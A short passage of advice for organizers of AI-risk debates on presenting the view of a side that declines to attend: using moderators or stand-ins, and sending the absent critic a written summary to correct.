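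Finding a substitute speaker is risky when a camp is divided. Mitchell and LeCun were on the same side at the Munk Debate, but neither could have argued the other's case as their own. A moderator can raise the missing side's objections, as Kestin did at Harvard. Debaters can also have an ally play the opponent, though when Shapira rehearsed with an ally, he played Hanson himself. Either way, the audience should know that nobody who holds the view has checked how it was presented.

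An organizer can also send a written summary to the person who stayed away, as Shah did. Correcting a few sentences takes minutes and doesn't require sharing a stage or accepting the organizer's question. If no reply comes, the organizer can quote the person's published argument, including their reasons for refusing, and say that they had a chance to correct the summary. For critics like Gebru and Torres, those reasons are a large part of the argument, so leaving them out would misstate their view.
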